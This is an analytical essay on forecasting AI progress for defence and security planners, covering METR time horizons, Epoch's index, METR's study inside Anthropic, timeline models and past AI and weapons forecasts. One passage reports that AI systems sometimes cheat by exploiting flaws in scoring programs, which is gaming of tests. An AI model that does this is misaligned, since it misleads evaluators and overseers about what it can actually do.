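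For security analysts, the success rate to use in a forecast depends on who bears the consequences of failure. An attacker who can try an intrusion many times and immediately see whether it worked may need a success rate of only 50 percent, or less. An agency that wants to hand its own work to AI without checking each result needs a much higher rate, and should expect AI to reach it much later.

### Where the measurement breaks down

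METR warned in May 2026 that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its existing tasks. Fitting the logistic curve requires tasks that a system sometimes passes and sometimes fails. Once a system passes most of the longest tasks, the length at which it would succeed half the time is beyond the range tested and must be extrapolated from the curve. Results on a few long tasks can then change the estimate by hours. The upper end of METR's range for Claude Opus 4.5 was already above 20 hours, which METR attributed to noise.

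Longer tasks would solve this, but foxphilip's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* noted, when the longest horizon was 12 hours, that they are increasingly expensive to build and check. Timing three people on each of twenty month-long tasks would take about 10,000 hours, four times as many hours of human testing as in the original study, where people failed nearly half of their attempts at the longer tasks.

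A separate problem is that a system can sometimes cheat by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the work, and METR then has to decide whether to count the run as a success. In June 2026, this decision affected the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol so much that METR did not regard its figures for the model as robust. With the curve's β at 0.86, counting enough cheating runs as successes to raise a system's pass rate from 50 to 65 percent at a given task length doubles its estimated horizon, a change as large as three to six months of normal progress.

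On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which evaluates public models on work relevant to AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review, the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities kept growing exponentially, but models did worse where success required judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

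A plausible reason for the difference is that developers improve models through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model when it succeeds at a practice task and works best when a computer can check the answer. It works less well when success is vague or takes a long time to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. A time horizon measured on checkable tasks is therefore probably a better guide to how useful AI will be for hacking, where a break-in either works or doesn't, than for judging an adversary's intentions.

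### Epoch's Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index uses item response theory, a technique from educational testing, to estimate each test's difficulty and each model's ability together from the models' test results. The index grew out of the combined scale that Ho and colleagues built in 2025. METR uses a similar curve but bases difficulty on how long tasks take people, whereas Epoch AI does not time people.

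Epoch AI can add harder tests as old ones become too easy, so its index is not limited to tasks below a fixed length. But index points can't be converted into hours or jobs. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 points, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol 162. Astra leads in mathematics with 170, but Fable 5.1 beats it in software engineering by 167 to 164, so the overall ranking can mislead an analyst interested in one field.

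An exponentially growing horizon is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so forecasters can continue METR's chart by converting points on Epoch AI's index into hours. GPT-4 scores about 126 on the index and GPT-5 scores 150. Between those two models, METR's horizon rose from 3.5 to 214 minutes, or 5.9 doublings, so one doubling corresponds to about four points. GPT-6 Astra scores 16 points above GPT-5, which would give it a horizon of about 54 hours. Nobody has measured a horizon that long. The estimate extrapolates from only two models and assumes that the relation between points and hours holds well past METR's last reliable measurement.

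The index has risen at a fairly steady pace for public models. It rose 16 points in the thirteen months from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, close to its rate of 14 points a year since late 2024.

### METR's study inside Anthropic

METR found a faster pace when it could see unreleased models. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its staff worked at Anthropic, where they held about fifteen interviews and had access to internal test scores, data on training compute and staffing, and records of how researchers use AI. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3.

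The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch's index. It adds Anthropic's internal tests to Epoch's public data, so scores on the two indexes are not directly comparable. METR found that AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). Growth rose from about 15 points a year to about 29, according to 新智元's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report. Anthropic had earlier published a factor of 1.7, and METR's is higher because it included newer unreleased models, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains.

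METR guesses that AI's help with research now accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not a cause. Much of the case for AI's role comes from what Anthropic's staff told METR. In informal polls on the company's messaging system, employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence, because employees gave them with little thought and because a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same factor.

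Readers cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR admits that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal, and its team disagreed about how to interpret the data. In a statement carried in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that publishing what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and would show other developers how to go faster.

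Critics also question how independent METR can be when it needs a company's permission to investigate it. Mother Jones reports that one co-author received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it, and that some METR staff have close social ties to people at AI companies. METR takes no payment from AI companies, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. METR's staff found that an Anthropic risk report from August had understated the acceleration, which is some evidence that they were willing to contradict Anthropic.

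The statistics are a bigger weakness. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the estimated speedup factor ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different analytical choices, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, so part of the apparent acceleration may be a return to normal. Methods for detecting accelerations are also prone to the false alarms that Ho and colleagues found. OpenAI, measuring itself on its own version of the index, reported 16.4 points a year since August 2025 against Epoch's 14, an increase of about 17 percent, according to a Russian trade-press article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

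Errors could also run the other way. METR notes that AECI has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects. METR also saw no bottleneck likely to stop progress in the next twelve months, though its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study. Anthropic's models have probably improved faster over the past year than before, at least on tasks a computer can score. The best available estimate is that the pace doubled, but a much smaller speedup fits the public evidence almost as well. The share of the speedup due to AI is a guess by people who saw evidence that isn't public.

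### From a horizon to a date

To predict when AI will transform research, a forecaster has to decide which task horizon is long enough. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, made the best-known attempt. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the group has called METR's chart "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes how the group's model originally used time horizons to forecast the arrival of the Automated Coder, an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The forecasters chose a time horizon that they thought such a system would have, estimated how much effective compute developers would need to reach it, and projected when developers would have that much. Because the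 model links horizons to effective compute rather than directly to dates, the forecast date is earlier if AI speeds up research on new algorithms.

The forecast date depends largely on the task length chosen as the threshold. This table shows the effect by extrapolating from 12 hours in February 2026 at a constant doubling time, a simpler method than the AI Futures model.

| Horizon taken as sufficient | Doublings needed | At 89 days | At 4 months | At 196 days |
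|---|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month (167 hours) | 3.8 | January 2027 | May 2027 | early 2028 |
| One work-year (2,000 hours) | 7.4 | late 2027 | mid-2028 | early 2030 |
| Ten work-years | 10.7 | autumn 2028 | autumn 2029 | late 2031 |
| A hundred work-years | 14.0 | mid-2029 | late 2030 | mid-2033 |

All twelve dates come from the same measurements. If the time horizon doubles every four months, setting the threshold at a hundred work-years instead of one month delays the forecast date by more than three years, and METR's data cannot show which threshold is right. Projects of a hundred work-years also require teams, budgets and changes of plan, which timed tests of one person don't measure. Lifland and colleagues concede that it is unclear what horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does.

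A second weakness is disagreement over whether the trend is superexponential, with each doubling taking less time or compute than the one before. Some forecasters expect this because an AI that can do a one-year project may need few new skills to do a two-year one. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10 percent less time. Infinitely many doublings then take 4 / 0.1 = 40 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in a little over three years. Reaching one work-month takes 13 months, instead of 15 with constant four-month doublings, and reaching a hundred work-years takes 31 months instead of 56. The shape of the curve therefore matters most for the distant thresholds, where there are no data to settle it.

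In August 2026 the group added two other ways of setting the compute threshold, one based on revenue and the other on coding uplift, which is how much faster AI makes a company's engineers. It prefers coding uplift. The forecasters extrapolate the uplift minus one, because an uplift of 1 means AI gives no help. If AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast, the next three doublings of this quantity give uplifts of 2, 3 and 5. Coding uplift relates directly to the work they want to predict, but the figures come largely from the engineers' own estimates.

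The METR study then changed the group's forecast more than any new time horizon had. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that it implied a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI, about what results from attributing 80 percent of a doubling, on a logarithmic scale, to AI (2^0.8 = 1.74). They now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher, an AI so capable that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than work without AI, in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Several methods give dates between early 2027 and mid-2028. One of them, a straight-line extrapolation of research taste (the ability to pick worthwhile ideas and experiments), gives July or September 2027.

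Several of these methods draw on the same study or on Anthropic's reports about itself, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Even the most aggressive version of the group's model had given less than 4 percent probability to a speed-up of 1.7 by November. To fit the model to METR's estimate, the forecasters kept only the simulated futures that matched it, and these gave a median of February 2027. This procedure takes as given a figure that METR calls highly uncertain, and it relies on a small, untested part of the model. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and largely shares the group's alarm, puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 below 50 percent.

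### The objections of Marcus and Naam

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of claims about AI, and the computer scientist Ernest Davis criticized the chart soon after METR published it in 2025. They argued that the time a person needs for a task is a poor measure of its difficulty for a machine, since a system may fail at tasks that take people seconds and succeed at tasks that take them hours. They also considered the 50 percent success rate arbitrary and objected to readers treating a trend in software tasks as a trend in intelligence generally.

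METR has a fair answer to the first two points. The time humans needed for its tasks explained 83 percent of the variation in average success rates, so length predicts difficulty within this set. Choosing a 50 percent success rate affects the length of the horizon, but the 80 percent horizon doubled just as fast in the 2025 data. Marcus and Davis have a stronger case on generalization. Kwa and colleagues themselves found evidence that horizons differ by a large factor between fields. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a November 2026 update, shows that success rates vary widely even within one company's research. Its agents succeeded on their own at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at 25 percent of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve its models.

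In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, published on the day of METR's November update, technology writer Ramez Naam uses the same OpenAI data to argue that the trend itself is misleading. He compares the forecasts with how AI performs on real work that employees give it. In October, OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight. That puts their 50 percent horizon near two hours, whereas the horizon on METR's tests had passed 16 hours months earlier. Naam adds that the horizon at 80 percent success grew far more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's chart would predict, so the gap is widening.

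OpenAI's published figures support part of this when fitted with METR's curve. In March the agents completed 23 percent of the two-to-four-hour tasks and 13 percent of the longer ones. If each task is assigned the geometric midpoint of its band, the 50 percent horizon rose from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October. That is a doubling every five months, which lies between METR's doubling times of 131 and 196 days, so this horizon did not stall. But the 80 percent horizon rose only from about 13 to 16 minutes. These are crude estimates from two bands of tasks, and the 80 percent horizons are far shorter than the tasks in either band. OpenAI also warns that employees may have changed which tasks they hand over as the models improved. If they handed over harder ones, progress was faster than the figures suggest.

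METR's defenders can also point to an earlier test, in which Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the task was novel or its environment kept changing. AI systems did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but improved about as fast on both. All of the tasks were scored automatically, so the test covers only part of the messiness Naam has in mind.

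Some of the gap in level may come from differences in how well the people used to set task lengths know the work. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer to fix problems in METR's software than the people who maintained it. AI systems performed about as well as the contractors' times predicted, and worse than the maintainers' times predicted. METR times people who are new to the task. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the company's code, a task it rates at 2.2 hours could, at the same ratios, take one of METR's testers 11 to 40 hours.

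The correction removes much of the apparent contradiction between the two sets of data, but it does not support the early dates. Employers would be replacing people who know the job, so insiders' time is the relevant measure for forecasting when AI can take over their work. A gap of 5 to 18 times equals 2.3 to 4.2 doublings. Even if the horizon keeps doubling every four months, a forecaster who reads METR's chart as if it showed insiders' time will predict the takeover date 9 to 17 months too early.

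## What earlier AI booms delivered to their defence sponsors

People who distrust the growth curves usually start from AI's history. American defence and intelligence agencies have paid for much of the field's research since the 1950s, and researchers have several times promised them systems that did not arrive on time. The field went through AI winters in the mid-1970s and around 1990. The missed promises differ in who promised what, how much the sponsor spent and whether the technology arrived later.

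### Simon and Newell's forecasts, and Dreyfus's reply

In November 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, told a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh that machines could now think, learn and create. He had prepared the talk with Allen Newell of RAND, which then worked mainly for the US Air Force. In *Heuristic Problem Solving*, Simon and Newell (1958) predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics valued, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. They had some grounds for confidence, since their program Logic Theorist had recently proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a classic treatise on logic.

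RAND then hired a philosopher, Hubert Dreyfus, to assess its AI work. His *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) carried a note that the views were not RAND's. It found the same pattern in game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition. Researchers succeeded quickly on the easy part of the problem, made bold forecasts and then stalled. In 1958 Newell, Simon and a colleague had written that their goals needed "only moderate extrapolation" from existing programs. Two years later their chess program lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old beginner. In 1960 the developer of a geometry program forecast that machines would prove interesting theorems in number theory within three years, and they did not.

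Dreyfus also argued that progress stalled because people rely on three abilities that digital computers lack. People notice what matters at the edge of attention, as a chess player spots an undefended rook without checking every piece. They tell the essential features of a problem from the accidental ones, and they tolerate ambiguity, settling the meaning of a word only as far as the occasion requires. He therefore expected programs to succeed where every rule and meaning was explicit, as in logic or noughts and crosses, but to make little headway with ordinary language or with games as complex as chess. He compared researchers who saw steady progress towards human intelligence to a man who climbs a tree and reports progress towards the moon.

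His near-term predictions were good. No computer was chess champion by 1967, translation proved as hard as he thought, and pattern recognition held back the rest of the field. He also quoted the mathematician Claude Shannon's suggestion that such problems might need a computer in which no single component did anything easy to describe. That fairly describes the neural networks behind today's AI.

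But Dreyfus blamed digital computers themselves, and thought real progress would have to wait for machines "of an entirely different sort". Today's neural networks run on digital chips. Dreyfus and Dreyfus later distinguished researchers who tried to program the mind as a system of symbols from those who simulated networks of neurons, and the 1965 critique holds up much better against the first group. He was also wrong about chess. He had observed that programs relying on plain calculation did at least as well as those imitating human shortcuts wherever anyone had compared them, yet he expected calculation to fail in chess because the possibilities multiply too fast. IBM's Deep Blue, which examined about 200 million positions a second, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. In the lecture slides *Alchemy and AI*, Wollowski (2024) claims that neural networks now outperform people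 in all of Dreyfus's four areas except problem solving. That overstates their performance in translation, and it predates the reasoning models of late 2024, which have done best at problem solving.

Newell and Simon attacked the critique, and Seymour Papert of MIT wrote a long rebuttal, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, which addressed, among other things, whether Simon had hidden the field's difficulties. Simon never withdrew the forecasts. In a 1998 email exchange with Rapaport, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, he called them "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again. The chess forecast came true after forty years instead of ten. A reasonable candidate for the important new theorem came in 1996, when a program at Argonne National Laboratory settled the Robbins problem, an algebra question open since the 1930s. Psychology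 never changed as Newell and Simon expected. They were partly right about the direction of progress, but a planner who relied on their dates would have been wrong by a factor of four.

### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

Machine translation is a clearer case, because the sponsors wanted a specific product and then paid for an independent review. The Department of Defense, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the National Science Foundation had funded machine translation research for about a decade, chiefly to read Soviet science. In 1964 they had the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories.

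ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) described the original goal of machine translation as English text "ultimately indistinguishable from text written by an American scientist". US agencies had spent about $20 million on it. The National Academies' *Government Support of Machine-Translation Research* lists $11.9 million from the Defense Department, mostly from the Air Force, $6.6 million from the National Science Foundation and $1.3 million from the CIA. The committee acknowledged that the total depended on which related work one counted.

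The boom had started with a demonstration in January 1954, when Georgetown University and IBM translated a set of simple sentences such as "TNT is produced from coal." Ten years later the committee ran a Russian article on space biology through four systems. One translation described experiments on "various/different cosmic aircraft", leaving the reader to choose the adjective. The committee noted that the 1954 sentences read better than any of the later output. They did so because someone had selected them, while the later systems had to translate whatever a Russian scientist had written.

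The committee also had evidence from readers. In a test commissioned by the Air Force, people who read unedited machine translations of physics papers were 21 percent slower and 10 percent less accurate than people who read human translations, and their comprehension was 29 percent lower. Even after a human editor had corrected the output, comprehension was 13 percent lower. Editing also removed most of the saving:

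| Way of translating Russian | Cost per 1,000 words |
|---|---|
| Government translators on staff | $40 |
| Air Force machine translation with human editing | $36 |
| Outside contractors | $33 |
| Joint Publications Research Service, a government translation office | $16 |

The Air Force's machine-translated documents took 109 days on average to reach the reader, though much of that delay came from editing and production. There was also no shortage of translators for machines to fill. About 500 translators were looking for work through the federal employment office in Washington, which had no requests for a full-time translator.

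The committee concluded that nobody had produced machine translation of general scientific text without human help, and that "none is in immediate prospect". It still wanted the government to support computational linguistics as a science. Pierce suggested $2.5 million to $3 million a year, more than the roughly $2 million a year the agencies had spent on average on machine translation. The head of the Academy's science-policy committee passed on Pierce's figures because some feared that the report, read alone, would end support for linguistics as well. Nelson (1967), in *Science*, treated the report as a significant step in the decline of machine translation. But its effect is easy to exaggerate. Pangeanic's *ALPAC report* notes that some American projects went on, and that the Air Force kept using its system until 1970 and then bought a better one.

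The forecast that "none is in immediate prospect" was right for decades. Free translation of ordinary text became widely available only in the 2000s, and good translation came later still. Victor Yngve of MIT, one of the experts the committee consulted, was also right about the longer run. He was convinced that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible, but said it was "anybody's guess" when.

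### Lighthill and the first winter

The next official verdict came from Britain, where a civilian sponsor, the Science Research Council, asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill to survey the field. It published his *Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey* in 1973. Lighthill divided the subject into practical automation, computer models of the brain, and the building of general-purpose robots, which its supporters saw as a bridge between the other two. He thought automation and brain modelling had produced worthwhile if disappointing work, but that the robot work had produced almost nothing.

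His main explanation was what he called combinatorial explosion. A program that searches through possibilities can solve a toy problem, but the number of possibilities multiplies with every step. If each step offers 30 options, looking four steps ahead means checking 810,000 sequences, and looking eight ahead means checking 656 billion. This was a real difficulty for the methods of the time, but researchers later got round it with faster machines and programs that learn which options are worth examining.

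The council then limited its support to a few universities. American funding shrank in the same years, partly because of a change in the law. The Mansfield Amendment of 1969 required Pentagon-funded research to have a direct relation to a military function, and DARPA became less willing to support open-ended work. The first AI winter was therefore only partly a judgement on AI's promises.

### Strategic Computing

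DARPA returned to AI in 1983 with *Strategic Computing*, the most ambitious plan of the period. The plan placed the United States "at the threshold of a new generation of computing technology". DARPA expected computers with human-like abilities to plan and reason, and vehicles that could carry out long reconnaissance and attack missions on their own. It justified the military need with examples such as a radar that had recently failed in combat. Four aircraft approached together and split in four directions, and the radar's computer jittered around the midpoint until it lost them all. Programmers at home needed several days to fix it, so DARPA wanted machines that could adapt in the field.

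According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology*, the programme's three showpieces were to be robotic vehicles for the Army, software to help the Navy manage battles, and a "pilot's associate" to help Air Force pilots fly and fight. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* reports that Clinton Kelly, the DARPA official who helped outline them, chose uses that matched the technology he expected and would intrigue the services. Each showpiece depended on several lines of research maturing together. Better chips would allow faster parallel computers, which would run the vision, speech and expert-reasoning programs to be installed in the vehicle or cockpit. The planners budgeted $50 million for 1984, $95 million for 1985 and $150 million for 1986, out of about $600 million for the first five years.

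DARPA spent over $1 billion on its Strategic Computing Initiative between 1983 and 1993, before the programme's "eventual collapse", according to an article in the defence magazine War on the Rocks. In its first demonstration, in 1985, the programme's autonomous land vehicle followed about a kilometre of road at walking pace, and shadows and changing light continued to disrupt its vision system. The pilot's associate, software meant to assist fighter pilots, did not get beyond flight simulators. Jack Schwartz, who took over DARPA's computing office in late 1987, had little faith in expert systems (programs that apply rules collected from human specialists) and cut AI funding sharply.

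The Navy did receive planning software, and near the end of the programme DARPA helped produce DART, a tool for scheduling the movement of troops and supplies. Planners used it in the 1991 Gulf War, and DARPA officials later claimed that it had repaid everything the agency had spent on AI in thirty years. That is the sponsor's own estimate, but the tool clearly worked. It was far more modest, however, than anything featured in the 1983 plan.

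The standard history of DARPA's Strategic Computing programme is Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002), which the agency commissioned and then stopped funding. Roland says a new office director reasoned that a favourable history would look like a whitewash and that DARPA's enemies would use an unfavourable one against it. Roland and Shiman never got full access to DARPA's records and relied partly on papers that former employees had kept in attics and basements. They found that veterans of the programme disagreed even about its goals, though most believed it had made a historic contribution to computing. The book's headings, which include "The Failure to Connect" and "The Disappearance of Strategic Computing", are less flattering. Roland leaves readers to choose among several interpretations.

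Strategic Computing looks better over a longer period. DARPA's *Breakthrough Technologies* (2015) lists automated voice recognition and language translation, alongside the Internet, among the eventual results of the agency's research. The programme funded some of the work on speech. It did not, however, deliver an autonomous combat vehicle in the early 1990s to officers who had expected one.

### A third of ground combat vehicles by 2015

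The next big promise came from Congress, which set a goal in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2001 that one-third of the armed forces' operational ground combat vehicles be unmanned by 2015. This goal was easier than DARPA's 1983 goal in one respect, because the act asked for "unmanned, remotely controlled technology", so remotely driven vehicles would have counted.

By 2015 almost none of the Army's ground combat vehicles were unmanned. The Army had sent thousands of small remote-controlled robots to Iraq and Afghanistan, but these were mostly for dealing with bombs and were not combat vehicles. It had planned larger unmanned vehicles as part of Future Combat Systems, a modernisation programme that Defense Secretary Robert Gates cancelled in 2009, mainly because of its cost and because its crewed vehicles did not suit the wars the Army was fighting. For a forecaster, the failure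 is therefore as much evidence about military procurement as about AI.

DARPA also offered prizes for driverless vehicles. In its first Grand Challenge, a desert race in 2004, the best entry covered about seven miles of a course of more than 140. Eighteen months later, five vehicles finished a similar course. Engineers from those teams later led civilian self-driving projects, and by late 2020 members of the public in Phoenix could hail a driverless car. A forecast based on the 2004 race would therefore have underestimated how quickly the technology would improve. The Army, however, adopted it far more slowly than the 2005 race would have led forecasters to expect.

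The same act set a goal that one-third of deep-strike aircraft be unmanned by 2010. The Pentagon missed it, although by 2012 nearly a third of all American military aircraft were unmanned, most of them small reconnaissance drones.

### Armstrong and Sotala's collection of predictions

Critics can say that sceptics picked the embarrassing cases. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tried to be more systematic. Among 257 published statements about the future of AI, made between 1950 and 2012, they found 95 that gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of these put it 15 to 25 years after the time of writing, whether they were written in the 1960s or the 2000s. Sceptics cite this as evidence that forecasters place AGI at a comfortable distance and move the date as the years pass. Sarma and colleagues mention the pattern as a known bias of expert surveys, but add that it rests on a limited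 dataset.

This evidence has considerable limits. It includes only predictions that someone thought worth publishing and someone else later found, so bold dates are probably over-represented. The forecasters meant different things by human-level AI, and Armstrong had to turn loosely worded passages into single dates. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' dates looked much like everyone else's, but the research group AI Impacts later found errors in that comparison. Predicting AGI at a constant distance doesn't prove bad reasoning either. A forecaster who gave AGI a 3.5 percent chance of arriving in each coming year would always name a median about 20 years away, and might be right to do so.

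The distance between forecasts and the dates they predict has not stayed constant since. Sarma and colleagues report that the Metaculus median moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, or from fifty years away to seven. The median in the survey of AI researchers moved from 2060 in 2022 to 2047 in 2023. The 2023 survey's distance of 24 years is still within Armstrong and Sotala's range, but the seven years on Metaculus is well below it. Either forecasters have learned something, or the latest boom has swayed them more than earlier ones did.

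### How well the analogy holds

Leaving out Lighthill, who reviewed a field and had no product to judge, the promises compare as follows.

| Promise | Public money | Result at the deadline | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess champion by 1967 | No budget of its own | Amateur play | Champion in 1997 |
| Translation good enough to use unedited, no fixed date | About $20 million by 1965 | Rough text that needed an editor | Everyday use from the 2000s |
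| Autonomous vehicle, pilot's associate and battle manager, roughly by the early 1990s | Over $1 billion | Prototypes and some planning software | Driverless taxis from 2020 |
| One-third of ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015 | Spread over many programmes | Small remote-controlled robots | Not met |

Every promise missed its deadline, but for most of them something close to the promised ability appeared decades later. The record is therefore much better evidence that such abilities arrive late than that they never arrive. It is also a small record, because there were really only two booms before this one, and the verdicts on them were not independent. Dreyfus drew on the Harvard translation researcher Anthony Oettinger when he claimed that the outlook for translation was grim, and Oettinger then sat on the ALPAC committee. The record also leaves out projects that worked, such as the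 forerunner of the Internet, which DARPA's computing office funded in the same decades.

The biggest difference between today's AI boom and earlier ones is money. Sarma and colleagues compare current spending with Cyc, an attempt to hand-code common-sense knowledge that they call the most ambitious single project of the 1980s boom. Cyc received roughly $500 million over a decade, while Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta were putting more than $300 billion a year into AI infrastructure in 2025. They estimate that the current spending is more than 100 times larger.

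That comparison sets one year of spending against ten. Current spending is 6,000 times Cyc's annual average of $50 million, but Cyc was a single project and its dollars were worth more. Strategic Computing averaged about $100 million a year, or some $270 million in today's money, so current spending is about 1,100 times larger. The commercial side of the 1980s boom was bigger than any one programme. People usually put the AI industry's 1988 sales at a few billion dollars. If the true figure was $2 billion, or about $5.4 billion now, today's infrastructure spending is only about 55 times larger. Sales and investment are not quite the same thing, but the gap is probably closer to a hundredfold than to the thousands. That is still very large, and planned spending has risen since 2025.

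It is harder to say what the firms' spending proves. Sarma and colleagues treat it as an implicit forecast by firms that stand to lose if they are wrong, but give three reasons to discount it. The spending and the firms' early dates for AGI are not separate evidence. Each firm may be spending because it fears a rival reaching AGI first, whatever it thinks of the odds. And a few very rich firms with few other attractive investments will spend heavily anyway. Large budgets do pay for larger training runs, which are a more direct reason to expect progress than the confidence the spending is supposed to reflect.

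In 1965 the Air Force's machine translations cost more than better ones from another government office, whereas millions of people and companies now pay for AI systems. Revenue gives only partial protection against an AI winter, however. Expert systems also had paying customers in the 1980s, and one that configured computer orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation saved the company tens of millions of dollars a year. But expert systems were expensive to keep up to date and broke down outside narrow subjects, and in 1987 the market for the special computers that ran them collapsed.

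In earlier AI booms, a few officials could start a winter. ALPAC had three sponsors, Lighthill reported to one council, and a new head of a DARPA office could cut AI funding by himself. Investors and customers fund the present boom, so more people would have to lose confidence to end it, although the spending is concentrated in a handful of companies.

The rhetoric has changed least since the earlier booms. Simon spoke of a "visible future" in which machines could handle any problem the human mind had tackled, and DARPA's planners wrote of crossing a threshold. Anthropic said in 2025 that powerful AI systems would emerge "in late 2026 or early 2027". Each forecaster gained from being believed, through research money, a budget line from the armed services or investment. Dreyfus complained that researchers whose programs disappointed could always fall back on longer-range optimism. But similar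 rhetoric is weak evidence that the technology is similar. Simon and Newell extrapolated from a few programs that were only a few years old, whereas current forecasters have measured compute, test scores and task lengths for years, over increases of many orders of magnitude.

ALPAC's comparison of 1954 with 1964 is probably the most useful precedent, because it shows how genuine results can mislead a field. The early sentences were real translations, but nobody had tried the system on the documents the sponsor needed to read. Pierce warned his sponsors that work with miniature models of language had "proved seriously deceptive". Naam's objection to METR's chart concerns the same gap between test material and real work. The gap is narrower now, since OpenAI's agents complete many research tasks on their own, while no translation system of 1965 could adequately translate a Russian journal.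 But an analyst forecasting what AI will do for a defence agency still learns more from a trial on the agency's own work, with its own staff as the comparison, than from a score on an outside test.

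## Other technologies that fell short of security forecasts, and some that outran them

AI is one of several technologies whose results came later than defence planners expected, or never came. Sceptics often list it beside missile-killing lasers, fusion reactors and quantum computers. People who expect fast progress have their own list, led by the atomic bomb and the intercontinental missile. Eminent scientists doubted each of these about twelve years before it appeared. The original forecasts for all these technologies are worth checking, because people who repeat a famous forecast tend to drop its conditions.

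### Directed-energy weapons

On 23 March 1983 President Ronald Reagan asked American scientists to develop a defence that could destroy ballistic missiles in flight. The resulting programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), was expected to rely heavily on directed-energy weapons (lasers and particle beams). Reagan warned that the task "may not be accomplished before the end of this century". Some advocates were more confident, and in December 1983 the physicist Edward Teller wrote to the White House science adviser that the X-ray laser, a weapon powered by a nuclear explosion, was entering its engineering phase.

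The American Physical Society then asked 17 specialists, some of them from weapons laboratories, to assess the technology. Their report, *Science and Technology of Directed Energy Weapons* (Bloembergen, Patel, Avizonis and others), came out in April 1987 after 18 months and compared the best performance anyone had achieved with what a weapon would need. The most developed chemical lasers had exceeded 200 kilowatts and needed at least 100 times more power. An iodine laser had reached 5 kilowatts and needed at least 100,000 times more. Excimer lasers, which fire pulses of ultraviolet light, produced about 10 kilojoules a pulse and needed 100 megajoules, 10,000 times as much. Researchers had demonstrated an X-ray laser, but nobody had shown that it could become a useful weapon.

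Tracking, aiming and power supplies needed similar gains, and all the parts had to improve together. The panel estimated that even in the best case researchers would need a decade or more just to learn whether such weapons could work. It added that decoys and other countermeasures might be easier and cheaper for an attacker to develop than the defence itself would be to build. The panel worked out the requirement from physics and measured the shortfall, rather than extrapolating a trend in laser power or looking up how similar projects had fared.

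Supporters of SDI disputed the result. The Heritage Foundation's *Why the Physicists' SDI Study Is Flawed* makes the fair point that the panel never substantiated its estimate of a decade. Gregory Canavan of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory made ten technical criticisms. He debated them point by point with Bloembergen and Patel in *Debate on APS directed energy weapons study*. The study also covered only part of the programme. George Pake, who headed its review committee, noted in *Physics Today* that SDI's managers were by then emphasising interceptors that destroy a missile by hitting it, which the panel had not been asked to examine.

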